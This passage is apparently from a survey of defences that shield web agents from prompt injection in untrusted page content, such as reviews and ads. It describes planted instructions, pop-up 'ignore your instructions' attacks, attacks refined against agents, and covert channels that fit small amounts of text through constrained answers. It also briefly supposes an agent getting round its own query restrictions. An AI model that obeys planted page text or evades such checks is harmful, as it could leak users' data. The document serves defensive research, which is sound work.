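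WebMCP, which Google's Chrome team released as an early preview in February 2026, lets a site offer agents functions to call instead of buttons to click. The marketplace could provide one function that searches for ties and another that returns reviews. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for website builders, recommends adding the label "untrustedContentHint" to any function that returns user-generated or outside content. W3C community notes describe WebMCP as a draft that is not on the consortium's standards track, and Chrome is still testing it with volunteer sites.

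The hint covers everything a function returns, so it would work well for a function that returns only reviews. But if a function returned the tie's price, the seller's description and the average rating together, all three would share one label. The marketplace would have to split the function up to separate its own words from the seller's. The hint also doesn't help an agent that reads the ordinary page.

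Google's sample instruction for agent builders (Chrome for Developers, 2026) classifies all data from WebMCP as strictly untrusted, whether or not the function carries the hint. This removes one incentive to mislabel, because an owner can't gain trust by leaving the hint out. The instruction also fits the threats listed in W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, where planted text can come from the website itself or from untrusted content on it. But if all data is already untrusted, the hint can only make the agent more careful.

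Optional labels tend to have gaps. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used way of connecting models to outside tools, lets developers label whether a tool is read-only or reaches outside systems. Agents are supposed to assume the worst about unlabelled tools, but the project reports that many developers omit the labels and that not all agents apply the cautious default strictly. That default is tolerable for a single tool, but a web agent that applied it to every unlabelled page element would be unable to use the menus or buttons on nearly every site today.

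Weekly's proposal (2026, *Proposal*) does apply to single elements. It would add an HTML attribute that records whether AI helped make an element, with values from "none" to "autonomous". The attribute describes how the content was made, not who supplied it, so a review that Eve typed by hand would have the value "none", like the marketplace's own delivery terms.

### Inference from a page without its text

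Most owners are passive, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the untrusted parts without labels or readable text. Their software removes the page's words and leaves its skeleton. It replaces each piece of text with its length, image descriptions and file names with a fixed word, and the readable parts of links with a placeholder. It also deletes scripts and styles. Tags, class names and other structural attributes remain. Without its star rating, Dana's review would look roughly like this:

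```
<div class="review-card">
  <span>[text:length:7]</span>
  <p>[text:length:28]</p>
  <img src="[image]" alt="[image]">
  <button>[text:length:7]</button>
</div>
```

Apart from their wording, Dana's name and the word "Helpful" now differ only in the tags around them. The class name "review-card" still shows that the whole block is a review.

The researchers gave this skeleton to Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with a short description of the site and examples of untrusted content. The model returned a list of CSS selectors. They then showed it the list and asked what it had missed, for three rounds in total. They instructed it to pick the smallest elements containing only untrusted text, so that hiding a comment would not also hide a button.

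The researchers scored the result by comparing it with their own labels. They grouped elements by tag and class, so all the review texts on a page counted as one group.

| Site | Correctly marked untrusted | Wrongly marked untrusted | Untrusted but missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

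The figures are averages over three runs. F1 combines both kinds of error into a score that reaches 1 when there are none. Missing a group is worse than wrongly marking one, because a missed group leaves a place where an attacker can write to the agent, while a wrongly marked one only hides something harmless. The percentages in each row are out of all the groups that the researchers or the model marked. Of the groups the researchers marked, the model missed 6.9% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab.

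Booking.com was difficult because most of its class names are meaningless strings such as "ss133neaa". Many sites have names like this because developers' tools often generate them. The model still found most of the boundaries by using the few meaningful names and the page's layout. The method's score was near perfect on Reddit, where users write almost everything of interest.

The scoring is lenient in two ways. A group with hundreds of reviews counts the same as a group with one element, so the table doesn't show how much text remained exposed. The researchers also counted a match if they had marked a container and the model had marked an element inside it, or the reverse. They argue that marking either one hides the same content. That is true if the inner element holds all the untrusted text, but if the model marked only the body of a forum post, the poster's name above it would stay visible.

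Removing the text protects the labelling model well. Eve can still change the length of her review, and perhaps the number of paragraphs, but she can't use words to persuade the model. However, the skeleton keeps IDs and other structural attributes, and a site that copied a customer's chosen name into one of them would let Eve's text back in. The researchers had to clean forum links for the same reason, since the address of a discussion often contains its title.

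A larger reservation is that the model was given a description of the site. For Booking.com, the description stated that property owners and guests write the listings, descriptions and reviews and upload the photos, so the model had to locate the listings but not work out whose they were. Someone could write such a sentence for each of the few thousand most popular sites. For an unfamiliar shop, the software would have to get this information from another source, most obviously the shop's own text.

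### Labels from an element's path

Prismata, the system by Villa and Tan, keeps the text but limits how much of it a model sees at once. It uses the fact that the DOM is a tree, so a single path leads from the root of the page to any button. The paths to two buttons on the bow-tie page might be:

```
page > main column > product panel > order form > "Buy"
page > main column > "Customer reviews" > review card > "Reply"
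```

Eve's sentence is on neither path. It is in the same card as the "Reply" button, but next to the button in the tree rather than above it.

Prismata's action gate judges each button, link and form field separately. A language model receives the user's task and the path to one element, including the element's own text, and decides whether the task needs that element. If the task is "order a bow tie", the gate should allow "Buy" and refuse "Reply". Eve's review can't influence either decision, because the model's input is the same with or without it.

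This protection fails when untrusted text is on the path itself. Prismata therefore uses a second procedure, Biba parsing, to work out who supplied each part. The procedure is named after K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model for computer systems, which keeps unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Under that model, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself.

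Prismata applies the same idea from the root of the page down. At each level, a language model sees the current element and the ones above it, but not its children or neighbours. The model assigns the element to one of the four classes of supplier, and software locks that decision before revealing the next level. A child's trust label can be lower than its parent's but never higher. When the model reaches a cue such as the heading "Customer reviews", everything inside gets the label "user content" and the model reads no further.

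A seller who can format a listing might add a heading like "Official information from the marketplace". If the parser has already labelled the listing as hosted-party content, the heading can't raise its own trust level. This rule loses some accuracy, because the parser has to label a container before reading its contents. The stars and the sentence inside a container called "card" might make it obvious that it's a review, but the parser can't use them. Villa and Tan accept this loss in exchange for the protection.

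Both procedures give each element a capability: the agent may use the element, may only read it, or doesn't see it at all. Prismata applies the stricter of the two:

cap(element, task) = min(cap_gate(element, task), cap_Biba(element, task))

If planted text causes the gate to allow a "Message" button but the parser has made the button read-only, the agent still can't click it, so an attacker has to cause errors in both. Villa and Tan distinguish three cases by where the planted text is.

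| Position of the planted text | Example on the marketplace | What protects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the path | Eve's review asks for a password change, but the path to the account settings doesn't pass through it | The gate's model never sees the review |
| On the path, after a cue | The path to a "Message" button runs through a container named "user-profile", then through a display name that a user typed | The parser labels the container and stops before the name |
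| On the path, with no cue before it | A button's text includes a shop's name, and all the containers above it have meaningless names | Nothing, although the models may still decide correctly |

Their informal proof covers each way an attacker could get past the system. In the first two cases, at least one procedure decides without being given planted text, and the minimum can't be more permissive than that decision. The attacker might instead try to bypass the labels, but the agent can act on the page only by naming an element, and ordinary software checks every such command against the labels before the browser carries it out. Another model, which is given only the task, decides which classes of supplier the task needs.

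The proof shows that planted text doesn't influence these decisions, but a model can still misjudge a button with no attacker involved. The second case also requires the parser to recognise the cue when it reaches it, and a heading like "What people are saying" is less clear than "Reviews".

### How often a cue is missing

The security argument depends on the third case being rare. Villa and Tan looked for it among the 90,408 untrusted elements from their survey of 5,664 pages. Only 1,086 (1.2%) contained anything that an agent could click or fill in. The others were mostly plain text, and nothing planted in them can be on the path to a button. Of the 1,086, all but 94 had a cue before the clickable part.

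Of those 94, 79 were ordinary links. Villa and Tan set these aside because following a link within a site shouldn't change anything if the developers have followed good practice, and links to other sites fall outside the attack they study. This leaves 15 buttons, form fields and similar controls, or 0.017% of all the untrusted elements. Setting the links aside is reasonable if the worry is a changed password, but less so if a link takes the agent to a page that the attacker controls entirely, since the agent will read that page too.

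The percentages also look low because they count all untrusted elements, most of which are text with nothing to click. Among untrusted elements with something clickable, 8.7% had no cue. Attackers don't choose elements at random, and one badly built seller page on a large marketplace could appear in this survey once but receive millions of visits.

Language models made both sets of annotations, first flagging the untrusted elements and then looking for cues. The errors in these two steps may be connected, because a model recognises a review partly from its heading and container name and so is most likely to overlook untrusted content that has neither. Anything it overlooked was treated as the developers' own and left out of the total. The 94 is therefore probably too low, and the survey can't show by how much.

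As far as anyone knows, none of the pages was under attack. This matters little for reviews, because a customer can't alter the containers around her text. But a seller or advertiser who controls formatting could choose a layout that puts text and a button together, so the rate on ordinary pages may not hold for pages that an attacker has designed. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about its sample. Its introduction describes more than 1,500 heavily visited sites, while the detailed account gives 2,832 domains from Common Crawl alone, plus the Mind2Web pages. Both give about the same number of untrusted elements, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the percentages.

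To check the labels, a human expert annotated 20 page captures, four from each of five WebArena sites, spending about an hour on each. Villa and Tan compared what the agent would be allowed to see under the expert's labels and under those of six language models. Precision, the share of elements a model allowed that the expert would also have allowed, was between 93% and 99%. The most precise model, GPT-5.4-nano, hid about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed.

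If a model lets 200 elements through, the expert would have hidden about two of them at 99% precision and about 14 at 93%. Most would be harmless on an ordinary page, but one wrong label can let an attack through. The test was small, with a single expert and no planted text. The five sites also use well-organised code from established projects, so Booking.com's meaningless class names would have been a harder test.

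### Recording which script wrote each element

Iqbal criticises inferred labels because they depend on a language model's judgement, the weakness they were meant to remove. His own system, INTACT, records where elements come from while the page is being built. Before any of the page's scripts run, it wraps the browser functions that create or change elements. Each time a script calls one of these functions, INTACT records which script made the call and which company's domain the script came from. If it can't identify the script, it treats the result as untrusted. No model reads the page during this process, so planted text can't influence the labels by persuading a model.

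A browser normally attributes everything in a document to that document's origin, even if an advertising company's script wrote it. In September 2026, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 sites and compared the browser's attribution with INTACT's record. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7% to them. The browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including nine in ten of those that accept typed text.

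Some of these elements contain no text from another company. INTACT counts an element as changed if a third party's script attaches a listener to it, which analytics companies do to record clicks. It can also misclassify a site's own material. The retailer Sam's Club serves its pictures from a separate domain, so INTACT classed them as third-party. Even so, the figures support the earlier objection to owner labels, because a developer can't write a selector in advance for an element that a script will add later.

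The record doesn't help with Eve's review, because INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver, and the marketplace delivers the review itself. Iqbal acknowledges a similar gap, using the example of a site that compares insurance quotes. INTACT attributes the quotes correctly if each insurer's script writes its own quote into the page, but if the comparison site fetches the quotes and displays them with its own script, INTACT attributes them to the site. He suggests tracking what a script has received from other companies, but hasn't built this.

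INTACT and Prismata therefore miss different kinds of content. If an advertising script inserts a promotional note beside the price, Prismata may find no cue that sets the note apart, but INTACT would record where it came from. Prismata could recognize a review by the clear heading above it, whereas INTACT would miss it because no foreign script inserted it. Software could combine the two and trust an element only if both agreed, although nobody has tested this.

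### Elements with more than one author

All of these methods mark whole elements, but a single element can contain words from several people. The marketplace might give each button on a results page a label such as "Add Silk Bow Tie by Bowhaus to basket" so that blind customers can tell the buttons apart. The developers wrote the pattern, and the seller supplied the product title and the shop's name. Treating the label as trusted lets the agent read the seller's words, while treating it as untrusted may make the agent lose access to the button.

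In visible text, a developer can solve this by putting the seller's words in their own element. Nikolić and colleagues assume, in the instructions they gave their model, that the site has already done so. But an accessibility label is an attribute, a single piece of text that can't contain elements. The marketplace could shorten every label to "Add to basket", but then a blind customer would hear the same words twenty times.

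In Prismata, such a button belongs to the third case unless a cue comes first. But if the parser uses a cue to recognise the surrounding panel as hosted-party content, the button inherits that label and becomes read-only at best, so the agent can see the tie but not order it. The outcome depends on whether the developers happened to put the buy button inside the seller's panel or beside it.

Text generated by the site itself can also pass on its users' words. Suppose the marketplace uses a language model to summarise the reviews and prints the summary in its own box: "Customers like the silk but find the clip weak." In the DOM, the box looks like any other part of the site. But a planted review could influence the summary, which, unlike the average star rating, can carry an instruction. Choudhary and colleagues treat anything derived from untrusted content as untrusted, however it was processed.

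The table applies the rules of three methods to parts of the bow-tie page. None of the researchers tested such a page, so the entries are inferred from their descriptions of the methods.

| Part of the page | Nikolić and colleagues | Villa and Tan | Iqbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's description | Untrusted, if the model knows that outside sellers write it | Hosted-party content | The site's own |
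| Average star rating | Trusted | User content if it is inside the review section | The site's own |
| Written summary of reviews | Untrusted, if the owner can't vouch for it | User content inside the review section, otherwise probably developer content | The site's own |
| Note inserted by an advertiser's script | Untrusted, if a selector matches it | External content, if there is a cue | Third-party |

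Three reasonable rules give the seller's description three different labels. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* calls the boundary on such pages "often ambiguous". For seller listings, the page's structure doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a shop that writes its own descriptions can use the same containers and class names as a marketplace.

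## How much of a task survives when untrusted parts are withheld?

Withholding all reviews from an agent prevents it from following the instruction in Eve's review, but also from finding out whether the tie stays in place. Several research groups have built agents that hold back untrusted text and measured how many ordinary tasks those agents still complete. The strictest designs keep the whole page away from the model that chooses the actions. Others hide only the parts labeled untrusted, or show them but stop the agent from clicking on them.

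### Planning before the page loads

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any outside text arrives. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan of tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against security rules. Suppose a user asks her agent to email a report to the address in a colleague's note. The quarantined model can extract the address, but an instruction planted in the note can't make the agent send a second email, because the plan has no step for one.

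The same summary reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo is a set of tests in which agents call named functions, such as one that sends an email. These functions suit a planner that must write the code to parse results before seeing any, provided it knows what each function returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add a description of the returned data to every tool, as CaMeL's own designers had done. Adding these descriptions is a small, one-time job when the set of tools is fixed.

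A web page has no such list of tools. When the bow-tie agent outputs "click element 101", the number comes from the software that captured the page, so it doesn't exist yet when a blind planner writes its plan. Screen coordinates don't help either, because what a click does at a given point also depends on the page. Many buttons also appear only after an earlier click. Villa and Tan conclude that CaMeL's kind of planning can't work on the web until something else specifies what each click does.

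Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, leave that job to a quarantined vision model. Their planner writes one long program before the agent looks at the screen, a method they call single-shot planning. To press "Add to basket", the program gets the button's coordinates from the vision model and clicks there. To make a decision, it has the vision model check a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is covering the page, and follows the branch that the planner wrote for a true or false result. The planner receives none of this information.

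Such a program is long because it has to cover everything that might be on the screen. The programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of the steps never run because they cover situations that don't arise. The researchers also wrote standard routines into the planner's instructions for tasks such as dismissing cookie banners and recovering from failed clicks.

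This design doesn't require sites to supply anything, but the agent loses a lot of ability. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a complete plan keeps a weak model on course. Foerster and colleagues also use a score that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Planted content can't add steps to the program, but it can mislead the vision model about which button is which.

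Planning in advance has drawbacks even without an attacker. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that planned fully in advance with one that chose each step after seeing the page. The full-plan agent stopped early more often and less often got as far as giving an answer. The paper recommends full plans for highly structured sites with rigid rules, and step-by-step planning where pages change or depend on data. By that standard, a blind plan would work better for the marketplace's checkout than for searching its listings.

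### Replacing clicks with named functions

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with functions that have fixed meanings, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket. A planner could then write a short program from the user's request and a description of the functions. To order the best-rated bow tie under $50, the program would run the search, discard anything more expensive, sort by average rating and order the first item. None of these steps would need a language model. If the user cared what reviewers wrote, the program could send each review to a quarantined model and use its answer as a value.

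The researchers reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena by hand and judged that such programs could handle all of them. Ordinary code would be enough for 81%, and the other 19% would also need a quarantined model, for example to find reviews that mention a particular fault. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and six annotators then settled disagreements together.

The 100% figure is an upper limit for one collection of tasks, WebArena. It assumes that every site has a complete and trustworthy set of functions, and no agent was run to test it. Existing sites are far from meeting that assumption. For example, WebArena's forum runs on Postmill, which has 16 functions that outside programs can call, enough for only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. WebArena also contains no requests such as "read my emails and do whatever they ask", which a blind plan can't handle because the instructions are in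 the untrusted text.

To reach it, a site would have to publish a function for every action its users can take and describe the inputs, outputs and effects of each. It would also have to document oddities, such as WebArena's shop expecting percent signs instead of spaces between search terms. If a site offers no functions, the agent's developers can write their own that click through the page in a fixed sequence, and repair them whenever the layout changes.

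An attacker can get back in if a language model writes these functions. A model that explores the live marketplace to learn how it works will read Eve's review along the way. Piet and colleagues give the example of a poisoned function that fetches reviews but also sends data to an attacker. Every later task that used the function would leak data too, even if the planner had never seen a web page. Piet and colleagues therefore want developers to write the functions by hand or validate generated ones before use, and they regard doing this for many sites as an unsolved problem.

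Some of the same researchers later built Baya, an agent of this kind, and described it in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. A coding model writes a Python program for each task and tests it on made-up responses, without access to the live site. Separate software then runs the program on the site. The researchers compared Baya with two ordinary agents that choose each action after reading the page. One could use only the browser, while the other also had Baya's functions and instructions.

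| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate (WASP) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step by step, with browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

The figures cover 581 tasks on four WebArena sites. The protected agent did best, although defences usually reduce utility. The second agent had the same functions, so its 11-point deficit comes from choosing actions step by step rather than from missing information. Baya's main drawback is that it takes more than five times as long as the browser-only agent.

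The result also depends on a lot of preparation. The researchers built the functions by hand for these sites and added new ones where WebArena's tasks needed something the site's own interface lacked. GitLab's interface alone has 1,028 functions. Baya would have nothing to plan with on a marketplace for which nobody had built these functions.

A fixed program also handles small surprises badly. If the user types "furnture", an ordinary agent will notice the empty results and correct the spelling, while a compiled program may report that it found nothing. Baya can rewrite its program up to three times after an error, but the planner receives only technical messages, such as one about an invalid search filter, and never text from the site. An empty result isn't an error, so the misspelling might not trigger a rewrite. Piet and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could ask the user to clarify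 or, with the user's consent and fewer permissions, switch to choosing its actions step by step.

### Hiding only the untrusted parts

Most of the bow-tie page is useful for finding a way around the site, and much of that material comes from the marketplace itself. Nikolić and colleagues therefore let the agent see the page and choose its actions one at a time, but hide the untrusted elements. They call the method Untrusted Content Masking. It relies on labels from the site's owner or from a model that has inferred them, and works as follows:

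1. A script replaces each untrusted element with a placeholder that shows a name and a number, such as "id: review-text:3". The layout and everything with a trusted label stay visible.
2. When the agent needs something from a hidden element, it sends a query with the element's identifier, a question in plain English, the type of answer it wants and any limits on that answer.
3. Software passes the question and the text of that one element to a quarantined model. The model starts afresh with each query, so text in one review can't influence its answer about another.
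4. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning, followed by an answer.
5. The software discards the reasoning and checks that the answer has the requested type. If it does, the software passes it to the agent.

An answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or one option from a list. The agent must set a minimum and maximum for numbers, and a list can have at most ten options. When choosing from a list, the quarantined model may also return "null" if it can't tell. The agent can query each element up to five times per task.

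The agent writes the question and the list of options before it sees any of the hidden text. If Eve's review completely took over the quarantined model, she could choose among the agent's options but couldn't add one.

### Buying the tie through placeholders

Suppose the user asks for a navy silk bow tie under $50 that, according to reviewers, stays in place all evening. The agent types "silk bow tie" into the search box and sets the marketplace's own filters for colour and price. It then sees a list of results in which placeholders have replaced the titles and photos, while the prices and average ratings are still visible, assuming the marketplace labels them as trusted. The agent might continue with these queries:

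| Hidden element | Question | Permitted answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the first result | Is this a bow tie? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Seller's description | Which fabric does the text name? | Silk, polyester, cotton, other | Silk |
| Dana's review | Does the reviewer say the tie stayed in place? | Yes, no, not mentioned | Yes |
| Eve's review | Does the reviewer say the tie stayed in place? | Yes, no, not mentioned | Not mentioned |

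The agent repeats the last question for the other reviews, counts the answers and clicks "Buy". Eve's request for the user's card details never reaches it. The quarantined model reads the request, but it can't post a reply, and none of the agent's questions allow a sentence as an answer. At worst, Eve could control whether the quarantined model returns "yes" or "no" for her review, and so change the count by one.

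Between the first two queries, the agent has to open the listing. It can do so without knowing the title, because a placeholder for a link still works as a link. This is convenient on the marketplace but riskier if the link leads to another site, where an attacker may own the page. Masking relies on the page's owner being honest, so it offers no protection on an attacker's page. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking only on a list of trusted domains, so an agent that enforced the list could refuse to follow links that lead outside it.

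The method works less well for other requests. The quarantined model receives only an element's text, so it can't judge from the photo whether the tie matches a navy suit. If the user asks what reviewers complain about, the agent can list likely complaints, such as the clip, the colour and the length, and check each review for them, but it would miss any complaint not on its list, such as a smell.

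### How much an answer can carry

The limits on answers also limit how much information an attacker could pass to the agent, even with full control of the quarantined model. An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among ten options carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Five choices from lists of ten carry about 16.6 bits, because there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations. Counting "null" as an eleventh option in each list raises this to about 17.3 bits.

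An attacker would need about 4.7 bits per letter to spell out words if all 26 letters were equally likely, so the 16.6 bits are enough for three letters. An instruction such as "navigate to evil.com", an example from Nikolić and colleagues, would take nearly 100 bits at a similar rate.

Numbers and dates can carry much more:

| Type of answer | Possible values | Bits in one answer | Bits in five answers |
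|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One of ten options | 10 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 19.9 | 99.7 |
| Any date from year 1 to year 9999 | 3,652,059 | 21.8 | 109.0 |

The published rules require a minimum and a maximum for numbers but don't restrict how far apart they are, and dates need no limits. Five answers with wide ranges could therefore encode a short instruction. The five-query limit also applies to each element separately, so an attacker with 20 reviews on the page can pass through 20 times as much data as an attacker with one.

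Capacity alone isn't enough for an attack, because the agent would also have to decode the message. If it asks how many times a reviewer wore the tie and receives 482,113, it will probably treat the number as a mistake, and it has no reason to translate the digits into letters. A more realistic danger is that the agent itself might try to get around the restrictions, for example by asking for a name one letter at a time. Its instructions forbid this, and the limit of five queries makes it impractical for all but the shortest names.

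Narrower ranges would be safer but would sometimes stop the agent from doing its job. To pay the grocer in the banking task, for example, the agent presumably has to request the account number with a range wide enough for any account. The calculation also counts all bits equally, although a single wrong "yes" about which account belongs to the grocer could do more harm than a hundred meaningless bits.

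### Results on built sites

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking on their ten mock websites with 100 tasks, half of which need untrusted content. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each served as the agent, working from screenshots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always the quarantined model. A program checked whether the agent had clicked the right elements or given the right answer.

Masking did not substantially lower the agents' success rates in either group of tasks, averaged over three runs. Median cost per task rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the group. Costs rose more for tasks that needed untrusted content because each query is an extra call to a model. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. The researchers think this is because less clutter on the page made the agents more likely to use a site's filters than to scroll through a long list.

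These are favourable conditions for masking. The researchers labelled every element as they built the sites, so the agents never encountered a wrong or missing label. They also wrote the tasks, and many of their examples in the second group ask for a short fact, such as the number of votes on a post or steps in a procedure. They acknowledge that the ten sites may share design patterns and may not represent typical web pages. The results show that agents can work well through placeholders when the labels are perfect and the answers are short.

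### Tasks that need free text

GitLab was a harder test because it is software that people really use. The researchers labelled its untrusted elements by hand and took 41 task templates from WebArena, such as inviting someone to a project or replying to a proposed code change. The agents solved most of them through placeholders, but declared four templates unsolvable:

- updating the title of a project's website in its code
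- finding the email address of the person with the most commits (saved code changes) to a branch
- finding the full name of a project's most active contributor
- naming the top three contributors to a project

All four require text that someone else wrote and that the agent can't list in advance. The agent can ask whether a contributor is called Anna, but it can't ask for the contributor's name.

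For these cases, the researchers added a second kind of query. Once the agent has declared a task unsolvable, it may ask the quarantined model for free text. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before it reaches the agent. With this option, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking.

User approval works well for a name or an email address, which the user can check at a glance. She also has more context than an ordinary security warning gives, because an instruction to visit a website would look odd as the answer to a question about someone's surname. But to be sure that a summary of 50 reviews contains nothing planted, she would have to read it closely, and perhaps the reviews as well, which is the work she wanted the agent to do. The design assumes that the user won't approve malicious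 text. The recovered tasks show that approval restores the agent's abilities, but they don't measure how reliably busy people would catch a planted sentence.

Four out of 41 is about 10%, but the share on other sites will depend on what people ask for. GitLab tasks often involve settings and lists, which the site controls. More tasks would probably need free text on a forum or a marketplace, where users want to know what other people think.

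Baya's designers also tested masking on GitLab, using the published labels and the same limit of 120 steps. The masked agent completed 75.3% of tasks, 17.6 percentage points below Baya, and took an average of 469 seconds. The test is useful because it was run by people who didn't develop masking, but they were comparing it with their own method, and Baya had functions built for GitLab. Because the comparison is between two defences, it doesn't show how many tasks the agent failed because of masking.

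### Attacks on masked pages

To test the protection, Nikolić and colleagues used the 12 GitLab attacks from *WASP*. The original attacks no longer worked against recent models, so they strengthened them. They changed the user's request so that the agent had to read the issue containing the planted text, then post one comment if the issue mentioned critical data loss and another if it didn't. They also gave the issues more plausible titles and disguised the planted instruction as a note from the user. For three of the attacks, a Claude model rewrote the text until it worked, using the agent's reasoning from failed attempts.

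The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model by now. The table gives the results with the researchers' error margins.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 ± 8% | 97 ± 5% |
| Written warning from *WASP* | 8 ± 8% | 100 ± 0% |
| Masking | 0 ± 0% | 100 ± 0% |
| Masking, with one wrong label | 6 ± 5% | Not reported |

There were 12 attacks, so 17% means two succeeded and 8% means one did. Zero successes in so few attacks would be weak evidence for a filter, because it might fail on the next one. The case for masking rests mainly on its design, which kept the planted text from reaching the agent, and the test confirms that the software worked as intended.

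In the last row, the researchers wrongly marked the issue description, which contained the attacks, as trusted, and some of the attacks succeeded again. The margins overlap with those for the warning and for no defence, so it's unclear how much protection remained. The researchers suggest that the agent resisted most of the attacks because its instructions still included a warning about malicious content on web pages. They had also refined the attacks against an unmasked agent. A determined attacker who knew about the wrong label could refine the text for that situation, and would probably succeed more than 6% of the time.

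Wrong labels are likely wherever a model has to infer them. On GitLab, the model that inferred labels from the page's structure missed about one in ten groups of untrusted elements. The guarantee therefore applies only to sites whose owners label everything correctly. Elsewhere, masking gives an attacker fewer places to reach the agent, but the agent still has to resist attacks in the untrusted elements that masking misses.

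### Removing content or making it read-only

Prismata, Villa and Tan's system that labels elements by their path through the page, filters the page instead of using a quarantined model to answer questions. Its policy model picks the classes of supplier that the task needs. Software then deletes everything from the other classes and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only, leaving each element's text in place but removing or disabling the identifier that the agent would need to click it.

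If the user only wants a navy tie, Prismata can remove all the reviews. If she wants one that reviewers say stays in place, the agent has to receive the reviews, including Eve's instruction. This is the main difference from masking. Eve may persuade the agent to post the card details, but the "Reply" button has no identifier, and the account settings are unavailable because the task doesn't need them. She can still try to misuse something the task needs, such as a form field at checkout. The advantage over masking is that the agent can summarise the reviews in its own words without the user's approval.

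Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. In the main tests, they used a pop-up that resembled an advertisement to try to make the agent click. One version offered a shortcut to the user's goal, another claimed that the task was already complete, and a third told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. The figures are averages over three runs.

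| Type of attack | Attack success, without Prismata | Attack success, with Prismata | Tasks completed, without Prismata | Tasks completed, with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

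Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The loss is small, but the agent failed at most of WebArena's tasks even when it could see the whole page, so the test can't show how Prismata would affect the harder tasks that a better agent could complete. Baya's browser-only comparison agent, using other models, completed 55.1% of a corrected selection of WebArena tasks. Utility figures from different papers therefore don't show which defence reduces task completion more.

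With Prismata, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and the drop was consistent across all three types. In a test on 20 tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. But pop-up advertisements are an easy case for a system that removes whatever a task doesn't need, since hardly any task needs them. The results show that removal works, but they provide much less evidence about the read-only rule, which has to protect an agent that has read Eve's review.

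Villa and Tan's test with *WASP* comes closer to that situation, because the attacks are in ordinary posts and issues and are designed to misuse the site's own features. Without Prismata, one of 21 attacks succeeded in one setting and none of 21 in the other. With Prismata, none succeeded in either setting, but the difference could easily be chance. Nikolić and colleagues' strengthened attacks would have been a harder test, but neither team tried them on Prismata. The main evidence for the read-only rule is still Villa and Tan's argument that software checks every command.

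The extra models also add time and money. Over 20 tasks, the cost rose 47%, from $1.105 to $1.623, or less than three cents per task. The increase is this small because Prismata reuses labels and other model output when the agent returns to similar pages. Without this reuse, the tasks would have cost another $2.92. An agent visiting many unfamiliar shops would benefit less from reuse than one working on a single site.

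The delay is more noticeable. In the same 20-task comparison, the agent's own requests to its model took 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 1,781 seconds with it. Prismata's policy model added 459 seconds, its action gate 1,098, and the parser that works out who supplied each part of a page 790. In total, the requests took two and a half times as long. The user's wait may grow by less, because Prismata can send many of its requests at once.

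## What if the task depends on the untrusted content itself?

If the user wants the best-reviewed tie, or a summary of what buyers complain about, her agent has to rely on text written by strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it. Masking still keeps Eve's instructions away from the agent during such a task, but Eve could still mislead it with a false review.

Untrusted text can do three kinds of harm here, and isolation doesn't work equally well against them.

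| Harm | Example on the marketplace | What isolation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | Eve's review gets the agent to post the user's card details | Prevents it, if every label is correct |
| False value | Eve's review makes the quarantined model answer "yes, the tie stayed in place", although she wrote nothing about that | Confines the error to answers about her review |
| One-sided text | The seller's cousin praises a poor tie in an ordinary review | Nothing, because the quarantined model reports the praise correctly |

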